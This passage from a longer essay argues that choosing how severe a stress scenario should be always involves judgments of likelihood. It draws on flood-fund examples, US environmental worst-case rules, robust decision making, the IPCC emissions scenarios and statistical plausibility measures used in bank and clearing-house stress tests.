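The argument fails when a designer assumes the largest possible loss, because that choice doesn't require judging how likely anything is. Some losses have a maximum. A bank cannot lose more on a loan than it is owed, and an insurer that has covered $3 billion of houses cannot owe more than $3 billion for damage to them.

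Physical limits are less secure, because someone has to estimate them. American engineers have long designed high-hazard dams and nuclear power plants for the "probable maximum precipitation", officially defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible at a given place. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) found no compelling case that rainfall has an upper limit, and noted that storms had exceeded some of the estimates. It recommended redefining the term as a depth with an "extremely low" annual probability of being exceeded, and put that probability for existing estimates at roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. Engineers who believed they were designing for the worst possible rain were designing for very rare rain. They had still made an extreme judgment about likelihood, because calling heavier rain impossible gives it a probability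 of zero.

A designer may also stop at what the organisation can afford, as security planners sometimes do. If the flood fund cannot raise more than $20 billion on any terms, its managers have no reason to change the scenario after hearing the hydrologist's news. But "we can't afford it" often means "it isn't worth the money". Suppose the managers could secure the other $80 billion for $100 million a year but decline because the unpaid damage averages only $40 million a year. Their decision then depends on the 0.05% probability used to calculate that average. The hydrologist's figure would raise the average to $4 billion a year, and they would presumably change their minds.

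Many designers use a past disaster. The fund might choose the worst flood of the last 100 years because its effects are well documented and nobody can call it impossible. If the managers always use the worst flood on record, they needn't judge how often such floods occur. An outsider who assumes that the years are independent and the climate has not changed can still calculate a 1 in 101 chance that next year's flood will exceed the record, but the managers may never have thought about that figure. They do judge likelihood if they pass over a worse flood from 300 years ago because "that couldn't happen now", but not if they pass over it because the records are poor.

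A regulator who only wants to compare firms can use any severity as long as every firm faces the same one, though the choice can affect the ranking. One insurer may do better in a moderate flood and another in a severe one, perhaps because the first has bought cover that runs out as losses grow. The regulator could choose the flood that best separates strong firms from weak ones without judging how often it happens. But comparison alone doesn't explain the choice once the regulator uses the losses to decide how much capital each firm must hold. A flood twice as bad would also allow the regulator to compare firms, but they would have to hold far more capital.

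The managers can also work backwards from failure by asking what sort of flood would use up their $20 billion. The size of the reserve then fixes the severity, but many different floods could use it up. Rebonato's *A Financially Justifiable and Practical Implementable Approach to Coherent Stress Testing* describes such exercises as a search for the most likely changes that could produce a given loss. The managers therefore have to rank the causes, judging for example that a failed sea wall is more likely than a burst dam, but they don't have to say how likely either one is.

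### Excluding what is not credible

The remaining objection is that calling a scenario "too remote" may not be a judgment about its likelihood. A designer might mean that no evidence suggests it could happen. American environmental officials spent several years trying to distinguish this judgment from one about likelihood.

From 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, required federal agencies to include a "worst case analysis" when they lacked important information about the harm a project might do, and to indicate how probable the worst case was. When the Council proposed dropping the requirement, it reported a common complaint that "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'" by adding another variable to the story (Federal Register, 1985). In one case a court had ordered the Bureau of Land Management to analyse the possibility that its herbicides caused cancer,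 although the bureau insisted that no credible data showed they could.

The Council therefore had to tell agencies which possible catastrophes to evaluate. In 1983 it had suggested a minimum probability, but withdrew the idea after critics said it would weaken the study of unlikely catastrophes. It then asked the public whether the threshold should depend on severity, probability or scientific credibility, and chose credibility. Under the final rule, printed in the Federal Register (1986), agencies had to evaluate even a very unlikely catastrophe if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis, but could leave out pure conjecture. The Council encouraged them to give probabilities when the data were fairly reliable, but did not require it.

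This comes close to a way of stopping that needs no likelihood judgment. An agency can say that nobody has shown a herbicide to cause cancer without saying how probable it is that the herbicide does. But the Council also made the analysis subject to the "rule of reason", under which courts had excused agencies from discussing "remote and highly speculative consequences". Weiss, in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, described the new rule as a "probability threshold". This seems too strong, since a well-understood disaster that comes once in a million years could pass a test of credibility. The word "remote" nevertheless allowed a vague upper bound on probability back in. (The rule itself is now history. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made final the removal of all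 its regulations of this kind.)

Rebonato objects on different grounds to treating plausibility as a statistical probability. He writes that a break-up of the euro was very plausible in the summer of 2012, but that the data available for estimating its probability contained no such event. This is a good objection to treating every likelihood judgment as a frequency in past records, but it does not show that plausibility was unrelated to likelihood. People took a break-up more seriously in 2012 than they had five years earlier because they thought it had become more likely. "A judgment about frequency" is therefore a loose description when the event is a one-off, because the designer's judgment may be only a degree of belief.

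### The break-even probability

After the stress test, the flood fund's managers must decide how to respond to the $20 billion loss. Some responses need no probability, such as correcting an out-of-date list of emergency contacts, which costs almost nothing. Berkowitz therefore overstated his case when he wrote that it is impossible to act on the results without probabilities, though expensive precautions are harder to justify without them.

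Suppose a flood barrier would cost $50 million a year and would wholly prevent the $20 billion loss. Let $C$ be the yearly cost, $L_0$ the loss it prevents, and $p$ the annual probability of that loss. The barrier prevents an average of $p L_0$ a year, so it pays for itself if $p L_0 > C$. Dividing by $L_0$ gives the break-even probability:

$$p^* = \frac{C}{L_0} = \frac{\$50\text{ million}}{\$20\text{ billion}} = 0.25\%$$

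The barrier is worth its price if the flood comes more often than once in 400 years on average. The managers don't need an exact estimate of $p$. They only have to decide whether it is above or below 1 in 400, which is still a judgment about likelihood.

The break-even probability of 0.25% depends on several assumptions. If the barrier has only a 50% chance of holding, it prevents half as much damage on average and the break-even probability doubles to 0.5%. If the barrier is certain to hold and also saves $10 million a year by keeping out small floods, the net cost is $40 million a year and the break-even probability falls to 0.2%. Managers who think that a loss large enough to ruin the fund is twice as bad as its dollar cost would halve the original figure to 0.125%, or 1 in 800.

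American security officials have used this method for threats whose probability they can't easily estimate. *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* notes that people have cited poorly understood probabilities as a reason to exempt security rules from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis*, which reprints a definition from the US Department of Homeland Security, explains that analysts calculate the lowest threat probability at which a policy's benefits exceed its costs. Decision makers must then judge whether the actual probability is higher, and if they believe it is, the policy is worth adopting on that measure.

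We can infer that a government that builds the barrier puts the flood's probability above 0.25% only if we know that it decided solely on average costs and calculated them correctly. A minister might think the probability is 0.1% and still build the barrier because a neighbouring city has one and voters are frightened. Another might think it is 1% and refuse because the treasury has no money. On average costs alone, both decisions are wrong by the ministers' own estimates, so anyone who inferred those estimates from the decisions would be wrong about both.

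The same caution applies to a scenario's implied frequency. The table gives a loss of $20 billion or more an annual probability of 0.5%. If a better model raised this to 2%, the implied frequency of the managers' scenario would quadruple, even though none of them had changed their minds. The implied frequency is the model's estimate of how often losses that large occur. To show that the managers believed it, a critic needs evidence about them, such as minutes in which they dismissed the $100 billion flood as too rare.

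## The case for scenarios without probabilities

Defenders of scenarios without probabilities can accept that choosing how severe a scenario should be involves some view of how likely it is. Their better argument is that nobody has more than a rough view, and that turning it into a number makes decisions worse.

### Why a number can do harm

Suppose a minister asks for the chance that the flood fund's sea wall will fail next year. Decades without a failure are only weak evidence of that chance, and even weaker if it has changed because the sea is rising or an enemy is studying the wall.

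An official who answers "0.4%" gives the minister something that looks like a measurement. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) warn in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* that people tend to take any probability distribution as a true guide to what will happen. Decisions based on poor expert guesses may put money in the wrong places. The managers can avoid this by leaving the number out, but they still have to decide which failures to cover. If they include a breach at one point and leave out a collapse along the whole wall, they have probably judged the collapse to be much less likely.

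A scenario can also reveal a weakness that is worth fixing however unlikely the scenario is. Suppose a hospital runs a flood exercise and discovers that both of its backup generators are in the basement. That is a weakness whether such floods come every 20 years or every 2,000, and a burst pipe could ruin the generators too. Lempert and colleagues make a similar point about climate policy, where better emergency response and more efficient energy use are worthwhile under a wide range of expectations. But the hospital has time for only a few exercises a year. A meteorite exercise might have revealed the same weakness, and the staff presumably chose the flood partly because they thought it more likely. If moving the generators is expensive, they also need to compare the flood's likelihood with a break-even probability.

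The third defence is that audiences may respond badly to probabilities. Directors who hear that a storm has a 0.5% chance of striking next year may stop listening, although the chance over 30 years is 14%. They may also look for a figure they prefer, since decision makers find experts' probabilities most credible when these fit their own values and priorities, according to Lempert and colleagues. These are reasons not to publish a probability, so they support only the weakest version of the neutrality claim. But an audience that isn't given a number may invent one.

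### Knight, Betz and the limits of knowledge

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, people can calculate the chances, as with dice, or estimate them by counting similar cases. For example, a champagne maker who loses a steady share of bottles to bursting can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Under uncertainty, there are no suitable similar cases to count, as when a firm launches a product unlike any other.

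Knight, whom people often cite as an authority for refusing to give probabilities, thought that people still have opinions about likelihood under uncertainty. He wrote that a businessman estimates how a venture will turn out and probably also estimates the chance that he is right. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, goes further, arguing that what people now call deep uncertainty "simply meant subjective probability" in Knight's work. He adds that Knight imagined a scientific way of measuring it, and that people now often use the term to block measurement. Cooke is right that Knight offers little support for having no view of likelihood, but Knight does support the more modest position that some estimates have much weaker foundations than an insurer's tables.

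In *What's the worst case?* (2010), the philosopher Gregor Betz starts from Knight's distinction. Forecasters cannot reliably assign probabilities to the behavior of some systems, such as the global climate, so they sometimes have to settle for saying what is possible. Betz asks how they could justify such a statement, especially one that identifies the worst case.

Suppose scientists have shown that the sea could rise by one metre this century, because a model consistent with everything they know produces that result. Nobody has shown whether a three-metre rise is possible. If the scientists report only what they have shown to be possible, their worst case is one metre, which may be far too mild. Including everything they cannot rule out would raise it to three metres, or to any larger figure that someone proposes and nobody can refute.

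Betz proposes that scientists sort outcomes into three groups: those they have shown to be possible, those that someone has proposed but nobody has confirmed or refuted, and those they have refuted. A planner would then know that a three-metre rise has been neither confirmed nor refuted, which the word "plausible" doesn't convey. She still has to decide whether to build for it. If she ignores it because she thinks it is probably impossible, she has made a likelihood judgment. She could instead ignore all unconfirmed outcomes as a rule, but then her town would have no protection against dangers that scientists haven't yet studied.

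### Robust decision making, step by step

Lempert and colleagues offer a more practical method. They define deep uncertainty as a situation in which decision makers do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the system works, how probable the inputs to their models are, and how to value the results. The usual approach, which they call "predict-then-act", is to settle the probabilities and then rank the policies. They propose starting with the policies and looking for the conditions under which each one fails.

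One way to do this is robust decision making, which Lempert and others developed at RAND, an American research institute. A robust plan does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, though it may be the best plan in only a few of them.

An imaginary coastal town is choosing between a low wall, a high wall, and a low wall on foundations strong enough to support a higher one later. The table gives the total cost of each plan, including flood damage, in millions of dollars.

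| Plan | Little sea-level rise | Gradual rise | Sudden rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High wall | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Raisable wall | 130 | 330 | 1,030 |

A real analysis would have thousands of columns. Analysts vary everything they are unsure of, such as the speed of the rise, the strength of storms and the price of concrete. A computer then works out how each plan performs in each combination. The analysts don't assign probabilities to the futures at this stage.

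They then pick a promising plan and sort the futures into those where it does well and those where it does badly. The raisable wall comes within $30 million of the cheapest plan if the sea rises little or gradually, but it does badly if the sea rises too suddenly for the town to raise the wall in time. They use statistical software to look for what the bad futures have in common, which is obvious in this table but might not be among 10,000 cases.

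Only now do the analysts ask how likely the bad futures would have to be to change the choice. Let $g$ be the chance of a gradual rise and $s$ the chance of a sudden one over the life of the wall. The high wall is cheaper on average than the raisable one if

$$900s + 200g > 170$$

If a gradual rise has a 50% chance, for example, the high wall is cheaper when a sudden rise has more than about an 8% chance. The town doesn't have to know $s$, only whether it is above or below 8%.

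The analysts also look for a cheap way to protect the plan against futures in which it does badly. Suppose that spending $20 million in advance on materials and permits would let the town raise the wall in time even if the sea rises suddenly. The plan then costs $150 million if the sea rises little and $350 million if it rises a lot, at either speed. On average, it is cheaper than both the low wall and the high wall as long as the chance of a large rise is between about 7% and 75%. Councillors might agree that the probability falls in that range much more easily than they could agree on an exact figure.

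Lempert and Schlesinger had used this approach for climate policy in 2002. Each of their strategies set a near-term rate for cutting emissions and specified the signs that would justify changing it. They worked out how probable drastic climate damage and a highly variable climate would each have to be before a government should abandon their proposed strategy for another. The other uncertainties they examined hardly affected the choice.

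Robust decision making does use probabilities, but fewer of them, and later in the analysis. Lempert and colleagues distinguish a factual claim, such as "4.5°C of warming is less likely than 2.5°C", from a statement that one policy beats another under any probabilities that make high warming more likely than low warming. People can accept the second statement without believing any particular set of probabilities.

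Analysts using this method must still decide how extreme a future to include. If the town's analysts include no rise above two metres, they will never see the high wall fail, and they probably stopped there because they thought a larger rise too unlikely. They also have to avoid treating the share of runs in which a plan fails as its chance of failing. If 300 of 10,000 runs contain a sudden rise, that number depends on how the analysts spaced their inputs.

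Lempert and colleagues concede most of this. They say the choice of models, input ranges and strategies is subjective, and that their approach is in many respects more subjective than the usual one, because people must decide openly which futures they will remain vulnerable to. They also think the usual approach is probably better where science can set firm limits on a problem, or where there are few ways to hedge.

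### The emissions scenarios of 2000

For 25 years, climate scientists have argued about scenarios without probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. A team led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic had produced them with six computer models and different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. The team held that nobody could assign likelihoods to the scenarios and that the full range best described the uncertainty.

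Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in the journal *Nature* in 2001 that if scenarios came without probabilities, users would supply their own. Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, recalls an IPCC meeting in Marrakech at which nearly all the members of the scenario team defended calling the six main scenarios "equally sound". One of the six describes an egalitarian world that shifts to clean technology, and another describes rapid growth powered by fossil fuels, with carbon dioxide tripling by 2100. Schneider thought it ridiculous to treat these two as equally likely. When he asked audiences at his talks which was more probable, no more than half a dozen people out of thousands chose the egalitarian world.

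A show of hands is poor evidence about the year 2100, but it supports Schneider's prediction about users, since his listeners readily ranked two scenarios that came without probabilities. Researchers also supplied their own probabilities. In July 2001, two climate modellers who wanted to calculate probabilities for future warming treated 35 of the "equally sound" emissions scenarios as equally likely, on the grounds that the IPCC had not said which were more likely.

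That same month Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) answered Schneider in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wrote that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues explain why in their 2004 essay. The forces behind emissions depend on one another and can change over time. The 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th, so probabilities based on past trends or existing models are a risky foundation for policy.

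Schneider asked colleagues who called the future unknowable why they weren't all working to stop the next ten-kilometre asteroid. Such an impact is possible and would be worse than almost anything climate change could do. His answer was that we know the odds of an impact, about 1 in 100 million a year, whereas he put the chance of "nasty events" from climate change at one in two or more.

The argument shows that everyone ignores some possibilities because they are unlikely, but not that anyone can work out the odds for emissions. Scientists can use past impacts to estimate how often asteroids strike, but they have no comparable past cases for estimating the odds of different emissions levels this century.

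The missing probabilities limited what scientists could tell politicians. In testimony to the US Senate, Schneider (2003) combined two of the IPCC's scenarios with low, middle and high estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He took the estimates from a probability distribution in which the high one had only a 10% chance of being too low. In the fossil-fuel scenario, warming passed 3.5°C before 2100 on the middle and high estimates, which implies a chance of at least 50%. In a scenario with cleaner technology, it passed that level on the high estimate, which implies a chance of at least 10%. To give the senators one overall figure, he would have needed a probability for each scenario. He called estimating those probabilities the next step for researchers, and expected the answers to remain controversial for a long time.

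The IPCC was not consistent. Its 2001 assessment report, in a passage headed *"Objective" and "Subjective" Probabilities*, describes subjective judgments of likelihood as "unavoidable" for many potentially important climate events.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

The quarrel returned over a later scenario called RCP8.5, which dates from 2011. It assumes a huge expansion of fossil fuels and leads to nearly 5°C of warming by 2100. It was the highest of its generation and came without a probability, but scientists and journalists widely described it as "business as usual", as the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes. That phrase suggests a likelihood, because it implies that the scenario is what will happen if nobody does anything about it. (Schneider had used the same phrase for the fossil-fuel scenario when he polled his audiences.)

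In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) called on people to stop treating the worst-case emissions scenario as the most likely outcome. They argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy.

The climate scientist Michael Mann replied the same day in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (Mann, 2020). He pointed out that Hausfather had recently made a similar argument elsewhere, predicting about 3°C of warming instead of the usual 3–5°C. An opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal* had then relied heavily on that argument while dismissing the need for rapid cuts in emissions. This illustrates the third defence, that some people who are told the worst case is unlikely will conclude that they can relax.

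Others defended the scenario itself. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) reports that total emissions so far were within 1% of those in RCP8.5, that RCP8.5 was the best match until mid-century under current and stated policies, and that its emissions in 2100 were "still highly plausible". The close match so far is weak evidence of which scenario the world will follow, because emissions scenarios of the same generation start from the same history and usually take decades to separate.

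In the 2020 letter *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, a third group of researchers, from RAND, the Dutch institute Deltares and Victoria University of Wellington, rejected both proposals as a foundation for assessing climate risk.

The two sides were partly talking about different uses. If RCP8.5 is unlikely, an engineer can still reasonably use it to check whether a sea wall would survive a very bad century, but an economist can't reasonably use it to estimate the damage that climate change will probably do. A label such as "worst case, much less likely than the others" would have warned the economist without giving a number. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) had already reported experts' assessments of how likely different emissions scenarios were.

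### The newest scenarios

One member of that team, Detlef van Vuuren, also led the design of the scenarios that climate modellers are now using for the next IPCC assessment. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe seven scenarios and again give no probabilities. They say that methods for estimating probabilities exist but rely on subjective judgments that many of their colleagues do not share.

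Van Vuuren and colleagues do, however, require every scenario to be plausible, which they define as having a "non-negligible likelihood". A scenario is implausible if its likelihood is too low to be relevant to the exercise's purposes. They set no numerical threshold and call plausibility a subjective judgment. One test they suggest is whether a causal pathway consistent with current science leads to the outcome. Under this test, a known mechanism counts as evidence of likelihood, much as a coherent narrative does under the EBA's guidelines.

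They used this standard to drop SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. They judge that its emissions have become implausible because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and emissions have recently grown more slowly than in the scenario. In their new top scenario, governments roll back current policies and emissions are "as high as plausible".

Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the highest scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model. The central estimates of warming by 2100 were 4.6°C, 4.9°C and 4.6°C for the three earlier generations and 3.3°C for the new one. The bottom of the range also moved, because the designers no longer consider it plausible that the world will stay below 1.5°C.

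The hydrologist's news about worse floods tested whether the flood fund chose its scenario based on likelihood. The climate scientists faced the same test in reverse when they came to think the worst futures were less likely, and they lowered the top of the range. Other considerations also shaped the set, such as the resources needed to run climate models, which limit how many scenarios there can be. But that limit doesn't explain why the highest of the seven scenarios reaches only 3.3°C.

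Part of the drop comes from correcting an older judgment. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, republished by Skeptical Science, Hausfather estimates that real progress accounts for about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between SSP5-8.5 and the path the world is on under today's policies. The rest exists because SSP5-8.5 was never particularly likely. He gets the 0.7°C by taking the average of a range of scenarios, about 3.5°C, as the path the world was on before, but concedes that nobody knows where in that range, or outside it, the world was heading. So even measuring progress requires a view about which scenario was likely.

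The new ceiling also depends on the end year. According to E&E News' *The worst case climate scenario is gone*, the new top scenario puts the world on course to reach roughly 5°C by 2150, the level RCP8.5 reached in 2100. An engineer designing something to last 130 years might not find the new set of scenarios much milder than the old one.

Van Vuuren and colleagues also partly rank their scenarios. They expect people to consider the highest and lowest less likely than those in between, because the designers had to push assumptions to the edge of what is plausible to create them. They leave any further judgment of likelihood to other researchers, and say that the future might fall outside the scenarios' range.

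### How much weaker is a bound or a ranking?

The defenders' best answer to these examples is that the remaining judgments are far weaker than probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues can say that SSP5-8.5 is too unlikely to include, and that their top scenario is less likely than their middle one, without knowing whether the top one has a 10% or a 1% chance. Defenders who give this answer concede that they rely on judgments of likelihood, but they can still claim to use no numerical probabilities.

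Suppose the imaginary insurer's analysts know only that one of their four storms strikes in 10% of years, and that no storm is more likely than a milder one. The average loss is $3 million a year if the minor storm accounts for the whole 10%, and $38.25 million if all four storms are equally likely, at 2.5% each. Both figures fit the ranking, as does everything in between, including the $7.35 million in the original table. People who agree on the ranking could therefore disagree about the average loss by a factor of nearly 13.

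Whether such weak judgments are enough depends on the decision. The insurer can't use them to set its premium, but the town can choose its wall even if the councillors agree only that the chance of a rise is between 7% and 75%.

A bound is also not always easier to defend than a number. The more damage a scenario would do, the lower the bound must be to justify ignoring it, and very low bounds require a great deal of evidence. Suppose the flood fund's managers will ignore any flood that costs less than $1 million a year on average. To ignore a $100 billion flood, they must believe that its annual probability is below 1 in 100,000. To reach the usual 95% confidence from past records alone, they would need about 300,000 years of records without such a flood, in a climate that never changed.

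## Measuring how likely a chosen scenario is

Analysts can estimate how likely a stress scenario is, or its implied frequency, even without 300,000 years of records and even if its designers never estimated it. Budnik, in *Stress Testing with Multiple Scenarios*, gives a reason to try: nobody knows how likely the scenarios in real stress tests are, which makes the results hard to interpret for policy.

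When a scenario has only one variable, analysts can count how often an outcome at least as extreme has occurred. If a country's output fell by 4% or more in 2 of the last 100 years, a fall of at least 4% has an implied frequency of about 2% a year. But a recession scenario has many variables, and a past recession may have had higher unemployment than the scenario but a smaller fall in house prices. Analysts then need a rule for deciding which combinations are at least as extreme as the scenario.

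### The Mahalanobis distance

The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis devised such a rule in the 1930s. His distance measures how unusual a combination of values is, given how much each one normally varies and how closely they move together. If $x$ is the list of values in the scenario, $\mu$ the list of their averages and $\Sigma$ the table of their variances and covariances, the squared distance is

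$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf{T}}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

For two variables the formula is simpler if we measure each shock in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much something fluctuates. With shocks $z_1$ and $z_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between them,

$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose a scenario has house prices and share prices both falling by 2 standard deviations. If the two are uncorrelated, $D^2$ is 4 + 4 = 8. If their correlation is 0.8, $D^2$ is 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4. The same falls are less unusual in the second case because the two prices tend to fall together.

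To turn the distance into a probability, analysts need a model of how the variables behave. Under a normal distribution with two variables, the chance of a squared distance of at least $d$ is $e^{-d/2}$. This is about 1.8% for the uncorrelated case and 11% for the correlated one. If house prices fell by 2 standard deviations while share prices rose by 2, the squared distance at a correlation of 0.8 would be 40, and the chance would be about 1 in 490 million.

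These percentages include unusual moves in every direction, not only bad ones. A boom in which both prices rise by 2 standard deviations is as far from the average as the crash. At a correlation of 0.8, a year in which house prices fall by two-thirds of a standard deviation and share prices rise by the same amount is also equally far from the average, though it might barely affect a bank. The chance that both prices fall by at least 2 standard deviations is about 0.05% if they are uncorrelated and 1% if their correlation is 0.8. Taking the 11% as the frequency of crashes this bad would therefore overstate it by a factor of 11.

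The answer also depends on how many variables the analysts include. Suppose they add a third variable, unrelated to the other two, and leave it at its average. In the uncorrelated case $D^2$ is still 8, but the chance of a combination at least that unusual rises from 1.8% to 4.6%, because there are more ways to be unusual. With 28 unrelated variables, the number in the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario, the chance would be 99.99%.

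### Searching for the worst loss within a limit

Analysts can also use the distance to choose a scenario. Thomas Breuer and colleagues proposed in 2009 that a bank should set a limit on the Mahalanobis distance and search all the scenarios within it for the one that causes the largest loss.

A hypothetical bank loses $30 million for each standard deviation fall in house prices and $10 million for each standard deviation fall in share prices, and the two prices are uncorrelated. Falls of 2 standard deviations in each, a squared distance of 8, cost the bank $80 million. A search of every scenario with a squared distance of up to 8 finds a worse one, in which house prices fall by about 2.7 standard deviations and share prices by 0.9, costing the bank $89 million. The two scenarios are equally plausible by this measure, but the designer who picked 2 and 2 by hand missed the larger loss by making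 the fall in share prices too large and the fall in house prices too small.

The search replaces a vague plausibility requirement with an exact one, but someone still has to set the limit on how unusual a scenario may be, and that is a likelihood judgment. Breuer and colleagues acknowledged that the distance also depends on a fixed distribution of the variables, which they had to estimate from historical data.

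In an early version of the method from 2001, the worst loss can also change when analysts add variables that have nothing to do with the bank's portfolio, as Cohort, Corbetta and Laachir (2021) point out in *Analytical scores for stress scenarios*. Suppose the limit is the distance that contains 95% of all combinations under a normal model. With two variables, the limit is about 2.4 and the imaginary bank's worst loss is $77 million. With 28 uncorrelated variables, the limit is 6.4 and the worst loss is $203 million, although the bank is still exposed only to house prices and share prices.

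Breuer later fixed the loss and looked for the least unusual scenario that would cause it, rather than fixing the distance and looking for the largest loss. For a loss of $80 million, that scenario is a fall of 2.4 standard deviations in house prices and 0.8 in share prices, with a squared distance of 6.4 instead of 8. Adding irrelevant variables doesn't change this answer.

Fixing the loss also brings us back to exceedance probability, which can differ between banks even when the scenario and the loss are the same. Under the normal model, the imaginary bank has about a 0.6% chance of losing $80 million or more. A second bank, which loses $20 million per standard deviation on each of the two prices, would also lose $80 million in the scenario with two falls of 2 standard deviations, but its chance of losing at least that much is 0.2%.

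Cohort and colleagues apply this idea to clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets and keep a fund in case their members default. European rules require clearing houses to size the fund using "extreme but plausible" scenarios. Cohort and colleagues score each scenario by comparing it with the most plausible one that would cause the same loss.

They tried the scores on 264 small portfolios of euro area bonds. They began with six scenarios in which yields on top-rated bonds and yields on all bonds moved in the same direction, then added four in which the two moved in opposite directions. The original six missed what a portfolio that bets on top-rated bonds against the rest was exposed to. One of the new scenarios caused that portfolio a loss about 2.2 times as large as the worst of the original six and was around 19 times as plausible. A larger loss never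 has a higher exceedance probability than a smaller one, but a scenario that causes a larger loss isn't always less likely.

### The Federal Reserve's pandemic scenarios

In *Severe but plausible*, Gavell, Kritzman and Kulasekaran use the Mahalanobis distance to examine the scenarios in the Federal Reserve's stress tests of large banks during the Covid-19 crisis. They object that the Federal Reserve called these scenarios severe but plausible without offering evidence or a way to measure plausibility. They argue that if the scenarios are too far-fetched, banks will tie up capital they could have used more productively, and lending and economic growth will suffer.

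They found the scenarios "not even remotely plausible" under conventional statistical assumptions and offered two ways to make them more plausible. The Federal Reserve could change the scenarios by the smallest amount that would make them marginally plausible under a normal distribution, or it could keep them unchanged and judge them against a distribution based on actual data.

The second remedy leaves the scenarios unchanged but can greatly change their estimated probabilities. Extreme values are much more common in financial markets than in a normal distribution. Statisticians often replace the normal distribution with Student's t, which has fatter tails. In the earlier case, house prices fall by 2 standard deviations and share prices rise by 2, with a correlation of 0.8. Under the normal distribution, the chance of a combination at least that unusual is 1 in 490 million. Under a t distribution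 with four degrees of freedom (fairly fat tails) and the same averages, standard deviations and correlation, it is about 1 in 440.

The two models' probabilities differ by a factor of a million, even though the models match on everything most people would think to check. Gavell and colleagues reject the scenarios on a first pass and partly reverse that judgment on a second. Their first result may reflect the assumption of a normal distribution more than the Federal Reserve's choice of scenarios.

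### Plausible, given a loss that large

A more recent proposal is to judge plausibility on the assumption that a large loss has already occurred. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) does this with large deviations theory, the mathematics of very rare events. The theory's central idea is that when a very rare event happens, it almost always happens in the least unlikely way.

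Write $L$ for the loss and $u$ for a high threshold. Under Deo's assumptions, the chance of exceeding the threshold is roughly

$$P(L > u) \approx e^{-\kappa\, t(u)}$$

Here $t(u)$ grows with the size of the loss. Each combination of shocks has a score, which is higher for less likely combinations, and $\kappa$ is the lowest score of any combination that would cause the loss. As $u$ rises, combinations with higher scores account for a vanishing share of the losses. Deo calls a scenario plausible if it lies close to the combinations with that lowest score.

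For the first imaginary bank, the most likely route to a loss of $80 million is a fall of 2.4 standard deviations in house prices and 0.8 in share prices. The most likely route to a loss of $160 million is exactly twice that, 4.8 and 1.6. On Deo's definition the second scenario is as plausible as the first, because it is what one should expect to have happened if the bank lost $160 million. But under the normal model the bank has only about a 1 in 5 million chance of losing that much. The definition ranks the ways of reaching a given loss but doesn't limit how rare that loss can be, so whoever chooses $u$ still has to decide how rare a loss to consider.

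Deo also uses the theory to generate scenarios worse than anything in the data. The method multiplies the largest risk factor in each past observation by a chosen amount and the smaller ones by less. If the amount is 2, for example, risk factors of 99 and 9 become 198 and about 13. In experiments on two simulated financial networks, the method reproduced the pattern of extreme losses, even where other methods generated no extreme losses.

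This method has an advantage over simply fitting a model because, as Deo points out, even a model with the right correlations can produce its large losses through the wrong combinations of shocks. But the method has to assume that whatever drove the worst losses on record would also drive much larger ones, so no amount of extrapolation from the old data would reveal a crisis with a new cause.

### The ECB's historical score and divergence metric

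In November 2025, Figueres and colleagues at the ECB applied several measures to the adverse scenarios in the EU-wide stress tests. Their historical score compares a scenario with past crises. For each variable, such as GDP or unemployment, the average of the mild episodes scores 0 and the worst episode scores 100. If GDP fell by 1% in the average mild recession and by 5% in the worst, a scenario with a 4% fall would score 75 for GDP.

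This score is easy to understand and needs no model of the economy. But it ignores how often the crises happened, so it isn't a frequency. It also depends on the country, because a scenario scores lower in a country that has been through a terrible slump than in one that hasn't. Figueres and colleagues therefore found wide differences between regions. Averaged over the variables, the score was highest for the 2023 scenario and slightly lower for 2025.

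Their second measure, the divergence metric, uses a model that predicts each variable from its own recent values and those of all the others. The model covers eight variables for each euro area country, including GDP, inflation, interest rates and house prices. Economists call the model's prediction errors shocks. The metric measures how far the distribution of these shocks would have to move to turn the official baseline into the adverse scenario.

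They report the result on a scale based on a coin. A value of 0.5 corresponds to a fair coin and means that the shocks don't have to move at all, while 1 corresponds to a coin that always lands the same way up. If $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and $n$ is the number of shocks, the value on the scale is

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{1 - e^{-2K/n}}\right)$$

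Eight variables over 12 quarters make 96 shocks. If only one of them moves, by $s$ standard deviations, then $K = s^2/2$. A move of 3.5 standard deviations scores 0.67, and a move of 10 scores 0.90.

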